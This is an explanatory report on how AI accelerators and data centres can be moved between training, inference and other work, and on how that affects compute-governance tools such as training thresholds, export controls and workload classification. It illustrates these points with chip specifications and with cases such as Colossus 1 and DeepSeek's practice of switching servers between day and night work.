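# Reusing AI chips and data centres for different work, and what it means for governing computing power

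## What does it mean to repurpose AI hardware, and why would a regulator care?

Repurposing AI hardware means using a chip, a cluster of chips or the building that houses them for a different kind of work than its maker or buyer intended. The chip is usually an accelerator, or AI chip, which is a processor for the large matrix calculations of AI, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) from Google. These chips mostly do two kinds of work. Training sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Compute governance is the attempt to govern AI through the chips, data centres and computation it needs. Many of its rules treat training and inference differently, so it matters that the same chips can often do both.

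Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, is a recent case of hardware moving from training one company's models to serving another company's users. Elon Musk's company xAI built it in 2024. In March 2025 it was the leading AI supercomputer in the world, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power draw of 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. In May of that year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, by then more than 220,000 GPUs, to serve Claude's subscribers (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). Musk wrote that he was content to lease the site because his own company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", in a post quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026).

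### From chip to data centre

An accelerator consists mainly of units that multiply matrices and a stack of fast memory beside them. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives figures for one Google chip, the TPU v5p. The chip can do about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point). Its memory holds 96 gigabytes and exchanges about 2.8 trillion bytes a second with the arithmetic units, a rate called memory bandwidth. A single matrix multiplication does not reveal whether it is part of a training run or a reply to a customer.

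Large models need many chips at once. Four TPUs sit on a tray attached to an ordinary host computer, and direct links join each chip to its neighbours. Links that carry data between chips, servers or sites are called interconnect. A pod is a group of chips that these fast links join into one unit; Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* defines it as a contiguous set of TPUs on a specialised network. A full v5p pod has 8,960 chips. A v5p reads its own memory roughly 25 times as fast as it can send data to its neighbours along one axis of the pod, and the data centre's general network, which carries data beyond the pod, is slower still. Nvidia's GPUs are wired differently, with every chip in a group able to reach every other directly, but data also move more slowly outside the group.

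A cluster is any set of chips that works as a single system, and a data centre is the building that supplies it with power and cooling. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 data centre opened, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

### What training and inference cost

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the chips run a batch of text forward through the model, compare its predictions with the real next tokens, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. In inference, they do only the forward part, without changing the weights.

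Two rules of thumb follow from this. On the way forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two further matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how to change the weights and one to carry the error back to the layer before, which makes 4 more. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the result in full. For a model with N parameters (another word for its weights) and D tokens of training text:

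- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP
- inference takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. A v5p pod at its theoretical peak would need about 17 days, or some 3.6 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak. An exchange with a user that totals 1,000 tokens, including both prompt and answer, takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than half a second on one such chip at its peak. Serving the model would use as much computation as training it after 30 trillion tokens, which a billion users would reach with 30 exchanges each.

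The rules are approximate. They leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, and this matters for long texts. In a model whose internal width is about 8,000, attention takes more computation than everything else only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, N should include only the parameters that the token uses.

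The same number of FLOP can place different demands on the hardware because inference is, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts it, "two tasks in disguise". Prefill reads the whole prompt at once. Each weight the chip fetches from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens, much as in training, so the arithmetic units limit the speed. Decode writes the answer one token at a time, each depending on the one before, so the chips have to fetch all the weights again for every new token.

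In the example, at two bytes per weight, that means moving 200 billion bytes to do 200 billion FLOP. A v5p can do about 160 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with a single user its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests together. But on a smaller Google chip, the TPU v5e, arithmetic becomes the limit on this part of the work only at about 240 simultaneous requests, which is hard to arrange without slowing the replies. A chip therefore works much the same way in prefill as in training, but quite differently in decode.

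### Levels and timescales of reuse

AI hardware can be reused at the level of the chip, the cluster or the building. Reusing a single chip may require only different software and a different set of weights. Reusing a cluster also depends on the links between its chips and the mix of chips it contains. Colossus 1 had problems with both, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had planned to join the site to two others more than ten miles away for training, but found the links between them too slow. The site also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, and when machines must keep in step during training, the faster chips wait for the slower ones. These problems probably matter less for serving users, because that work splits into many smaller jobs that need not keep in step across the whole site. Reusing a building may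 involve replacing the chips. A cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI data centre keeps its power connection and perhaps its cooling, but gets new machines.

Reuse also happens on two timescales. Hour by hour, an operator can move chips from serving users to research when demand drops at night, and back in the morning. Over the hardware's life, ageing chips move from frontier training to less demanding work as newer ones arrive, a process called the cascade. Together, these shifts determine what the installed base, meaning all the chips in service at a given time, is used for on any particular day. Some cases fall in between. Musk described the Colossus 1 arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, so the site could in principle go back to its earlier work.

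It is hard to tell from totals how much of the world's computing power is repurposed in either way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development (which includes training) in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. That is a large shift for one year, but OpenAI's capacity also grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so more than two thirds of its December capacity was new. The company could have changed the balance by using new chips for inference, without reassigning any old ones.

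The same estimates show that companies often run jobs on chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. When chips switch to a new job, they may therefore also switch to a new customer, and the owner may know little about what that customer is running.

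### Why governance attaches to computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and it is hard to stop people using them once they are public. Chips, however, are physical objects. Large numbers of them are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a regulator can count chips and measure their specifications. Few companies make or design them. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power.

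AI chips can be counted, at least roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated around 20 million by May. But Epoch AI notes that the unit converts chips by their peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory bandwidth, which decode depends on. This matters for reuse because two chips with the same rating may differ a good deal in how well they suit a given job.

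Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the deployment of models cannot be enough for the most severe risks. One copy of a model runs on a small amount of hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft. A model can also do harm far beyond the place where it runs, for instance by helping to design a pathogen whose description then spreads. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips in a few large sites. On this argument, the main thing a regulator needs to know about a cluster is whether it is being used for training.

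Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but objects that compute governance has become "a governance of training". Models now also gain ability after training, during inference, by reasoning at greater length or by producing many attempts and choosing among them. If Ansari is right, regulators need to know more about what serving hardware is doing and should be less reassured when a cluster is labelled "inference". The two sides disagree about which use deserves attention, but both need some way of finding out how the hardware is being used.

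### What each tool takes for granted

Governments and researchers have put forward four main kinds of tool, each of which rests on some fact about how people use hardware.

A training-compute threshold imposes legal duties on a model or its developer once training passes a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than the example model above would need. Such a threshold relies on the computation that matters taking place in training and on somebody being able to add it up correctly.

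Export and cloud rules restrict who may buy advanced chips or rent time on them. These rules rely on sellers being able to learn what customers will do with the hardware, and on that use not changing later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on checking end use after the sale but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals what kind of job a chip is running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies use billing records and basic technical data to determine a job's type and how much computation it used. This assumes that training and inference leave different traces, even when a customer wants to hide which one it is running. Many proposed regulations implicitly rely on this assumption, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training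 With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes.

Hardware limits would restrict a chip to one kind of use. For example, capping the speed of its links to other chips could allow it to serve users but not join a large training run. Such a limit is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or limits how people use the chip. It would work only if training requires a hardware capability that useful inference does not.

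These assumptions rest on a difference between what hardware is and what it is doing. A regulator can establish the model of chip, the number, the owner, the site and the stated purpose of the purchase. These facts are fairly easy to collect and slow to change. What the hardware is doing is harder to observe and can change within the hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on both kinds of fact. It says governments can be confident that no secret and dangerous development is under way if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and those chips are "verifiably doing something else". It also says that strong mechanisms on the chips themselves may one day let governments control how people use them without first locating them.

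Who owns AI hardware and how much computing power it has are a fair guide to who is running what on it, as long as the hardware keeps doing the job it was bought for. Reuse breaks that connection. For example, Epoch AI's table of record-holding data centres lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, twenty months before Anthropic announced the lease, apparently because the table shows each site under its current tenant. The owner's name and the capacity estimate are useful to a regulator, but they wouldn't help it find out who was running what in that building in September 2024.

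## What decides whether a chip built for one job can do another?

Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* that the core computation in modern AI models, whatever their design, is large matrix multiplication. An accelerator that multiplies matrices quickly can therefore, in principle, run most AI jobs. How much speed it loses in a new job depends on its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and size, links to other chips, supported number formats and available software.

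### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

The roofline model gives an upper limit on how fast a chip can do a given job. Suppose the job takes W FLOP and has to move Q bytes between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. On a chip with a peak speed of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least W / P seconds and the data movement at least Q / B seconds. The chip can do both at once, so the job takes at least the longer of these two times. Dividing W by that time gives the limit:

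- attainable speed = the lesser of P and B × (W / Q)

A job's arithmetic intensity, W / Q, is the number of FLOP it does for each byte it moves. On a graph of speed against intensity, speed rises steadily until it reaches the chip's peak, P, at an intensity of P / B, and then stays flat. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth, B, limits the speed and some of the arithmetic units are idle.

Two Nvidia chips show how much the result depends on the job. The H20 is a slower relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to fit US export limits. Take decode, the token-by-token stage of inference, with 16-bit weights and 32 requests processed together (a batch of 32). The chip fetches each 2-byte weight once and does 2 FLOP with it for each request, which makes 64 FLOP, or 32 FLOP per byte. With 16-bit weights, the intensity simply equals the batch size. Leaving out all other memory traffic,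 the model gives these results (1 TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s):

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 989 TFLOP/s | 148 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Intensity needed to reach the peak | 295 FLOP per byte | 37 FLOP per byte |
| Attainable speed in decode, batch of 32 | 107 TFLOP/s | 128 TFLOP/s |
| Share of peak speed in use | 11% | 86% |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but can generate text 19% faster. With a model of 30 billion parameters, which would fit in either chip's memory, an H20 could generate at most 2,100 tokens a second and an H100 1,800. In training, where arithmetic sets the limit, an H100 could process up to 5,500 tokens a second and an H20 only 820.

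Nvidia's specifications list the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic as 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice the figure in the table. The higher number relies on sparsity, a feature that speeds up the work when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An ordinary model doesn't meet that condition. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 989 TFLOP/s without sparsity for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H20 figures match those in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes running the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at the technology company Ant Group.

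The H20's lead is narrow and depends on batch size. The H20 reaches its peak speed at about 37 requests per batch, and the H100 is faster from about 44. At 295 requests the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, the same ratio as in training. The H100 is also faster at prefill unless the prompts are very short.

Results from practice broadly fit the roofline model. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic can also limit the H20. They used speculative decoding, which drafts several likely tokens with little computation and has the language model check them together, so that the chip does more arithmetic but reads from memory less often. With one request at a time, longer drafts raised the H20's output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With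 32 requests, longer drafts cut it from 675 to 554, because the chip no longer had arithmetic capacity to spare.

A more recent comparison, between the H20 and Nvidia's much newer B300, shows that peak arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to decode speed. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, the B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H20 with 141 GB of memory, counting 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 and 8-bit on the H20, and 1.67 times the bandwidth. Its best decode speed was only 1.42 times as high, at 384 tokens a second against 271. Both decode speeds are for a single request, the case that suits the slower chip best, so the comparison is little help in estimating the cost of serving many users. The B300 result also came from a separate report.

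Two features of AI models mostly favour chips with high memory bandwidth. First, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation in a KV cache. Each request has to read its own cache, so larger batches don't reduce the reading per request. Second, mixture-of-experts models do fewer operations per byte read. If such a model sends each token to one in sixteen of its sub-networks, a batch of 32 gives each sub-network about two tokens, so the chip does about 2 FLOP per byte on those weights instead of 32. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, suggest that the trend towards fewer operations per byte may justify the design of Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which needs 226 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, against 300 to 560 for its main rivals.

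Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. An older chip therefore falls behind newer ones less in decode than in training. By Nvidia's figures, the A100 has 32% of the peak 16-bit speed of its successor, the H100, but 61% of the bandwidth, so it would be 61% as fast in the decode example.

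### Memory size

A chip also has to hold the job's data. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so serving it from 80 GB H100s takes at least two. Training it takes much more because the chips must store other numbers alongside each weight. With Adam, a standard optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), a common arrangement uses 16 bytes per parameter:

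- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how a change in the weight would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.1 TB of memory, enough to fill 14 H100s, before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. A chip that can serve a model on its own therefore often can't train it. The memory load can be split across a group of chips, but they then depend on fast links between them.

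Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can take far less memory than full training. Stojkovic and colleagues describe low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of parameters. Most of the weights stay fixed and need no gradients or running averages, so memory use is much closer to that of serving. A chip with too little memory for full training may still be able to fine-tune a model this way.

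In inference, memory size also affects speed because the KV caches of all active requests have to fit in memory alongside the weights. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, at 141 GB. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model on one chip, Nvidia used a batch of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200. The weights must have been stored at 8 bits or fewer to fit on the H100, and they left little room for anything else. The larger batch let the H200 use each weight it fetched for four times as many requests.

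The engineers who tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided their H20s by memory size for the same reason. They used the 141 GB version for decode, which has to keep every active request's cache, and the 96 GB version for prefill, which does not. A server of eight 141 GB chips had room for only one request when the conversation was a million tokens long. Splitting the model across two servers made room for four.

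### Links between chips

Training needs links between chips because they must combine their results at every step. When groups of chips train copies of a model on different batches of text, each group calculates its own gradients, and the groups must average these before any can continue. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 140 GB. An H100 can send 450 GB a second to other chips in its server and 50 GB a second to other servers, according to Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen. A single chip would therefore take 0.3 seconds to send the full set within the server and 2.8 seconds to send it outside. Real systems divide the transfer among many chips and overlap it with arithmetic, but the traffic still grows with the size of the model.

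Separate copies of a model exchange no gradients during inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, with little more than tokens passing between groups, whereas large training runs link thousands. A chip with fast links to its nearest neighbours but slow links beyond them can therefore be good for inference and poor for training.

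The H20 is close to this description. Inside a server, its links carry 900 GB a second, counting both directions, compared with 400 for the H800, another Nvidia chip for China. But in the Ant Group comparison, an H20 server has four network cards and an H800 server has eight, so each H20 gets 25 GB a second of network bandwidth, compared with 50 for each H800.

Spreading inference over too many servers can also reduce each chip's output. Zhang and colleagues tried dividing DeepSeek-R1's sub-networks among 16 chips and among 32. With 32 requests per chip, each chip generated 675 tokens a second in the group of 16 and 585 in the group of 32. About half of the traffic between sub-networks stayed inside a server in the smaller group, compared with only a quarter in the larger one. At small batch sizes, the larger group performed better because each chip had fewer weights to read.

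### Number formats

Processors store numbers in formats of different lengths. A shorter format takes less memory and allows faster arithmetic, but it is less precise. Chips have separate circuits for different formats, so a chip may be very fast in one and slow in another. These are the peak speeds of three Nvidia chips for numbers with a decimal point, in TFLOP/s without sparsity:

| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
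|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | No support | No support |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | No support |
| H20 | 1 | 148 | 296 | No support |

The range of number formats that chips support has grown with AI. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's main processing cores gained hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. Before that, programs could only imitate it in software. Nvidia added dedicated matrix circuits in 2017 and 4-bit arithmetic with the generation it released in 2024.

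A chip that lacks a number format can usually still do the job, but more slowly. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with some weights in a 4-bit format that H20s cannot process directly. The LMSYS engineers kept the weights of the sub-networks at 4 bits in memory and did the arithmetic with 8-bit inputs. This saved memory and bandwidth, but the arithmetic was not as fast as it would be on 4-bit circuits. In one configuration, the smaller weights left room for 4.5 times as many tokens in the KV cache.

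*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that number format is an unreliable sign of whether a chip is being used for training or inference, because developers have already trained large models with short 8-bit numbers rather than longer ones. Google has also added 4-bit arithmetic to its newest training chip.

### Software

Developers usually write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates them into instructions for the chip. If another chip has a good compiler, moving a job to it can take little work. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that code for Google's previous generation of TPUs also runs on the newest one, with the compiler handling the differences in wiring. It also announces a preview of direct support for PyTorch, which should make it easier to bring in models from outside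 Google.

Getting a chip to do a new job quickly is harder than getting it to do the job at all. Nvidia's H100 and H20 have matrix instructions that process data in blocks of 64 rows, which wastes work when a batch is small. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the multiplication to allow smaller blocks and gained about 8% at a batch of two. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a long series of such changes raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens a second, with 32 requests per chip and no change to the hardware. Estimates of what a chip can do in a new job may therefore be too low if they rely on software not yet tuned for that job.

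### Chips sold for training or inference

Google announced two specialised chips in April 2026. According to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company had expected demand for inference to rise and decided several years earlier that customers would benefit from specialised designs. The TPU 8t is mainly for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The TPU 8i is for inference (serving users) and for post-training, the later phase that refines a model's behaviour and reasoning.

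| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 12,600 TFLOP/s | 10,100 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Active chips in the largest pod | 9,600 | 1,024 |

The differences between the 8i and the 8t reflect the limits already described. The 8i has more memory and bandwidth for decode, and its larger on-chip memory can hold more of the KV cache. It also has a circuit that speeds up combining results from its processing cores. The 8t does arithmetic faster and has a circuit for looking up entries in large tables, which involves irregular memory access.

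The 8t and 8i are also wired differently. Each 8t connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. This is efficient for dense training, where most traffic goes to neighbours, but in a grid of 1,024 chips a message can take up to 16 steps to reach its destination. Google's new layout for the 8i cuts that maximum to seven. This helps mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send a token to any other.

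Both chips can do work outside their main job. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both "support the full AI lifecycle", and Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads". The specifications support this, since the 8i has 80% of the 8t's peak arithmetic speed, whereas the H20 has 15% of the H100's. In a job limited only by arithmetic speed, five 8i chips would do the work of four 8t chips.

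The larger obstacle to pre-training on the 8i is probably the size of its pods. A full 8i pod has about a twelfth of the arithmetic speed of a full 8t pod, so a large training run would have to send more of its traffic over slower links. We can't tell from Google's performance claims how much this would slow training, because Google compares the 8t with its predecessor at training and the 8i with the same predecessor at inference. But Google did not design the 8i to be bad at training, and it recommends the chip for post-training, which also changes a model's weights.

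*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions in November, making four new TPU systems in a year. The 8i Max puts two chips in one package for work with long texts, and the 8tx replaces Google's own host processors with AMD's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

A chip's name may reveal little about what it can do. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells two lines of accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a report that Inferentia can train models, although AWS markets the line for inference. Whether it can train depends on the generation. AWS's *Neuron Glossary* lists the first Inferentia as supporting only inference, and Inferentia2 as supporting both training and inference.

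Inferentia2 is almost the same chip as the first Trainium. The main difference, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen report, is that Inferentia2 has two ports for links to other chips and Trainium has four. In an interview reproduced by ALLPCB, AWS's Hutt explained that chips connected in a ring are enough to generate tokens, while training needs a full mesh of connections inside the server. AWS could therefore save money on Inferentia2 by leaving out ports.

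The chip with four ports didn't do much large-scale training either. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen describe both chips as uncompetitive for training generative models because of weak networking and software bugs, and they judge the first Trainium better at inference than at training. Amazon used both chips to train simpler models, such as ones that detect credit card fraud, and to run inference for Anthropic and for its own shopping assistant.

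In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen called Trainium2 unproven for training and expected most of the chips to go to inference. It has since been used for both on a large scale. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that trains and serves Anthropic's Claude models.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that some chips may be too rigid to use for training at all. Training requires a chip to keep intermediate results, run the backward pass and repeatedly write new weights to memory. A design that supports only a fixed sequence of forward steps can't do this. The first Inferentia is the clearest candidate, although AWS's short description doesn't distinguish hardware limits from missing software support.

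Memory size alone won't identify such chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists Qualcomm's AI200 as an inference product, but each card has 768 GB of memory. Two of them could hold the 1.1 TB that the 70-billion-parameter training example needs.

Chip makers have a commercial reason to avoid making chips too specialised. They must set the balance between a chip's parts years before customers use it, while AI models keep changing. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen warn that a poor guess leaves some parts idle and turns others into bottlenecks. A chip that does several jobs reasonably well is a safer investment than one whose only job may disappear. Most large accelerators will therefore probably remain capable of some training unless buyers or governments ask for something else.

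### Work outside AI

Scientific computing often needs 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors can build up over the many steps of a simulation. A chip built for both AI and scientific computing can move between them easily. The H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, more than three times as fast as the A100. The H20 reaches only 1 TFLOP/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The H20's high memory bandwidth helps little, because arithmetic speed becomes the limit once a program does more than two operations on each 64-bit number it fetches, compared with about 160 on an H100.

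Reusing scientific hardware for AI is easier than the reverse, and the gap is likely to widen. A supercomputer with recent GPUs already has fast 16-bit circuits. But chip makers have less reason to give space to 64-bit circuits as AI makes up more of their sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 64-bit speed has taken between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double, depending on the set of chips, and conclude that 64-bit speed has become a lower priority for Nvidia.

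GPUs were originally designed for graphics. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate circuits for different drawing tasks with a pool of identical cores that could do a wider range of calculations, which made the chips useful for science and later for AI. Nvidia still sells some of the same silicon for both gaming and data centres. The L20, a data-centre card for China, uses the same AD102 chip as the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card. The L20 has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory (Guru3D, *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*). GDDR is cheaper and slower than the stacked memory beside most AI chips.

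An L20 could hold the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each, but training takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the same card could hold only 3 billion parameters during training. Cards of this class are suited to serving and adapting small models. Frontier training would take a very large number of them, and they would spend much of their time exchanging data. For reuse in gaming, only some data-centre GPUs have the cores that calculate light and reflections in modern games, and TPUs have no graphics circuits.

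Some chips used to mine cryptocurrency can do other work, while others can only mine. In a proof-of-work currency such as Bitcoin, miners run many variants of a message through a hash function, which turns each one into a fixed-length number, until a result meets a set condition, such as starting with enough zeros. A GPU can do this and later switch to AI, within the limits of its memory and links. Most Bitcoin miners instead use chips whose circuits compute only one hash function. New software cannot make these circuits multiply matrices, so a Bitcoin mine that turns to AI needs new machines.

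### Which moves are easy, costly or impossible

The table covers cases where the owner controls the hardware and can install software on it. "Costly" means that the chip can do the work but needs many more chip-hours, or much more engineering, than hardware designed for that work.

| Move | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H100 from training to inference | Easy | It has all the necessary formats and software, though much of its arithmetic speed goes unused in decode |
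| A100 from training to decode | Easy | It keeps 61% of the H100's bandwidth |
| H20 from inference to large-scale training | Costly | It takes 6.7 chips to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, and links between servers are slower |
| TPU 8i from serving to pre-training | Possible; probably costly at the largest scale | Arithmetic speed is 80% of the 8t's, but pods are much smaller |
| Inferentia2 from inference to training large language models | Costly | It has few links, and users reported software bugs |
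| First-generation Inferentia from inference to training | Impossible with AWS's software | AWS supports inference only |
| One 80 GB chip from serving to fully training a 70-billion-parameter model | Impossible without other chips or outside memory | Training needs about 1.1 TB |
| H100 from AI to 64-bit scientific computing | Easy | It has fast 64-bit circuits |
| H20 from AI to 64-bit scientific computing | Costly | Its 64-bit speed is 1/67 of the H100's |
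| Gaming GPU to serving small models | Easy | The model fits in the card's memory |
| Gaming GPU to frontier training | Costly | Memory is small and links are slow |
| TPU from AI to graphics | Impractical | It has no graphics circuits |
| GPU from mining to AI | Easy for small models | It is a general processor, but memory and links may be limited |
| Bitcoin mining chip to AI | Impossible | Its circuits compute only one hash function |

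## Can a running cluster, or a whole building, change jobs?

An operator can switch servers from inference to training overnight, and back in the morning, without changing the hardware. Turning a building into an AI data centre takes far longer, because the power supply may be the only valuable part the new owner can keep.

### Switching within a day

Suppose a company serves a model with 70 billion parameters from several hundred servers and wants to train on some of them at night. A typical switch has six steps:

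1. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, picks the servers to release. The load balancer, which distributes users' requests, stops sending them new ones.
2. The servers finish the replies they are writing. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 3,000 tokens takes one minute. If the operator can't wait, another server can take over a conversation by copying its KV cache or by reading the whole text again.
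3. The inference software shuts down and clears the chips' memory. It doesn't need to save the weights because storage already holds a copy.
4. The scheduler groups the free servers, preferably ones with fast links between them, and starts the training software.
5. Each chip loads its share of the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of the training run. At 14 bytes per parameter (the 16 needed in training, less the gradients), the checkpoint is 980 GB. Storage that delivers 50 GB a second could supply it in 20 seconds.
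6. Before demand rises in the morning, the training job saves a new checkpoint and stops. The servers load the model's weights again, answer a few test requests and rejoin the load balancer.

In the last step, if each of 100 servers needs its own 140 GB copy of the weights, the same storage would take nearly five minutes to supply them all. Starting the software and finding faulty machines probably take longer. But even if switching took half an hour each way, a server released for eight hours would still train for seven.

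Fine-tuning jobs and small experiments suit borrowed servers better than large pre-training runs do, because they need fewer chips and can stop at short notice. A large pre-training run divides the model and each batch of text among a fixed set of chips, and has to divide them again whenever the number changes. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheduler that lends idle inference servers to training jobs and lets some of those jobs add or drop servers as availability changes. In a simulation using 15 days of records from clusters with more than 3,500 GPUs, the scheduler cut the average time that training jobs waited for chips by about a third.

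*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of an account by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, describes how the company ran inference on all its servers during the day, when demand was high, and released some of them for research and training at night. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, inference used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800 chips, so the peak was 2,224 chips and the average 1,814.

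This released an average of 410 chips over the day, the gap between peak and average use. That is 9,840 chip-hours, or 18% of what the servers could provide. If inference had stayed at its peak for 12 hours, it would have used an average of about 176 servers for the other 12.

DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to its technical report. At 9,840 chip-hours a day, the released servers would have needed about nine months to do that much work. They added usefully to DeepSeek's research capacity but would have been slow for training another V3. DeepSeek did not report how busy the servers were after their release, and the figures cover only one day.

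The switch was easier because DeepSeek used the same type of chip and the same number formats for training and for answering users. In both, it did most matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format and the central part of attention in a 16-bit one. An inspector visiting at the busiest time of day might have found all of these servers answering users.

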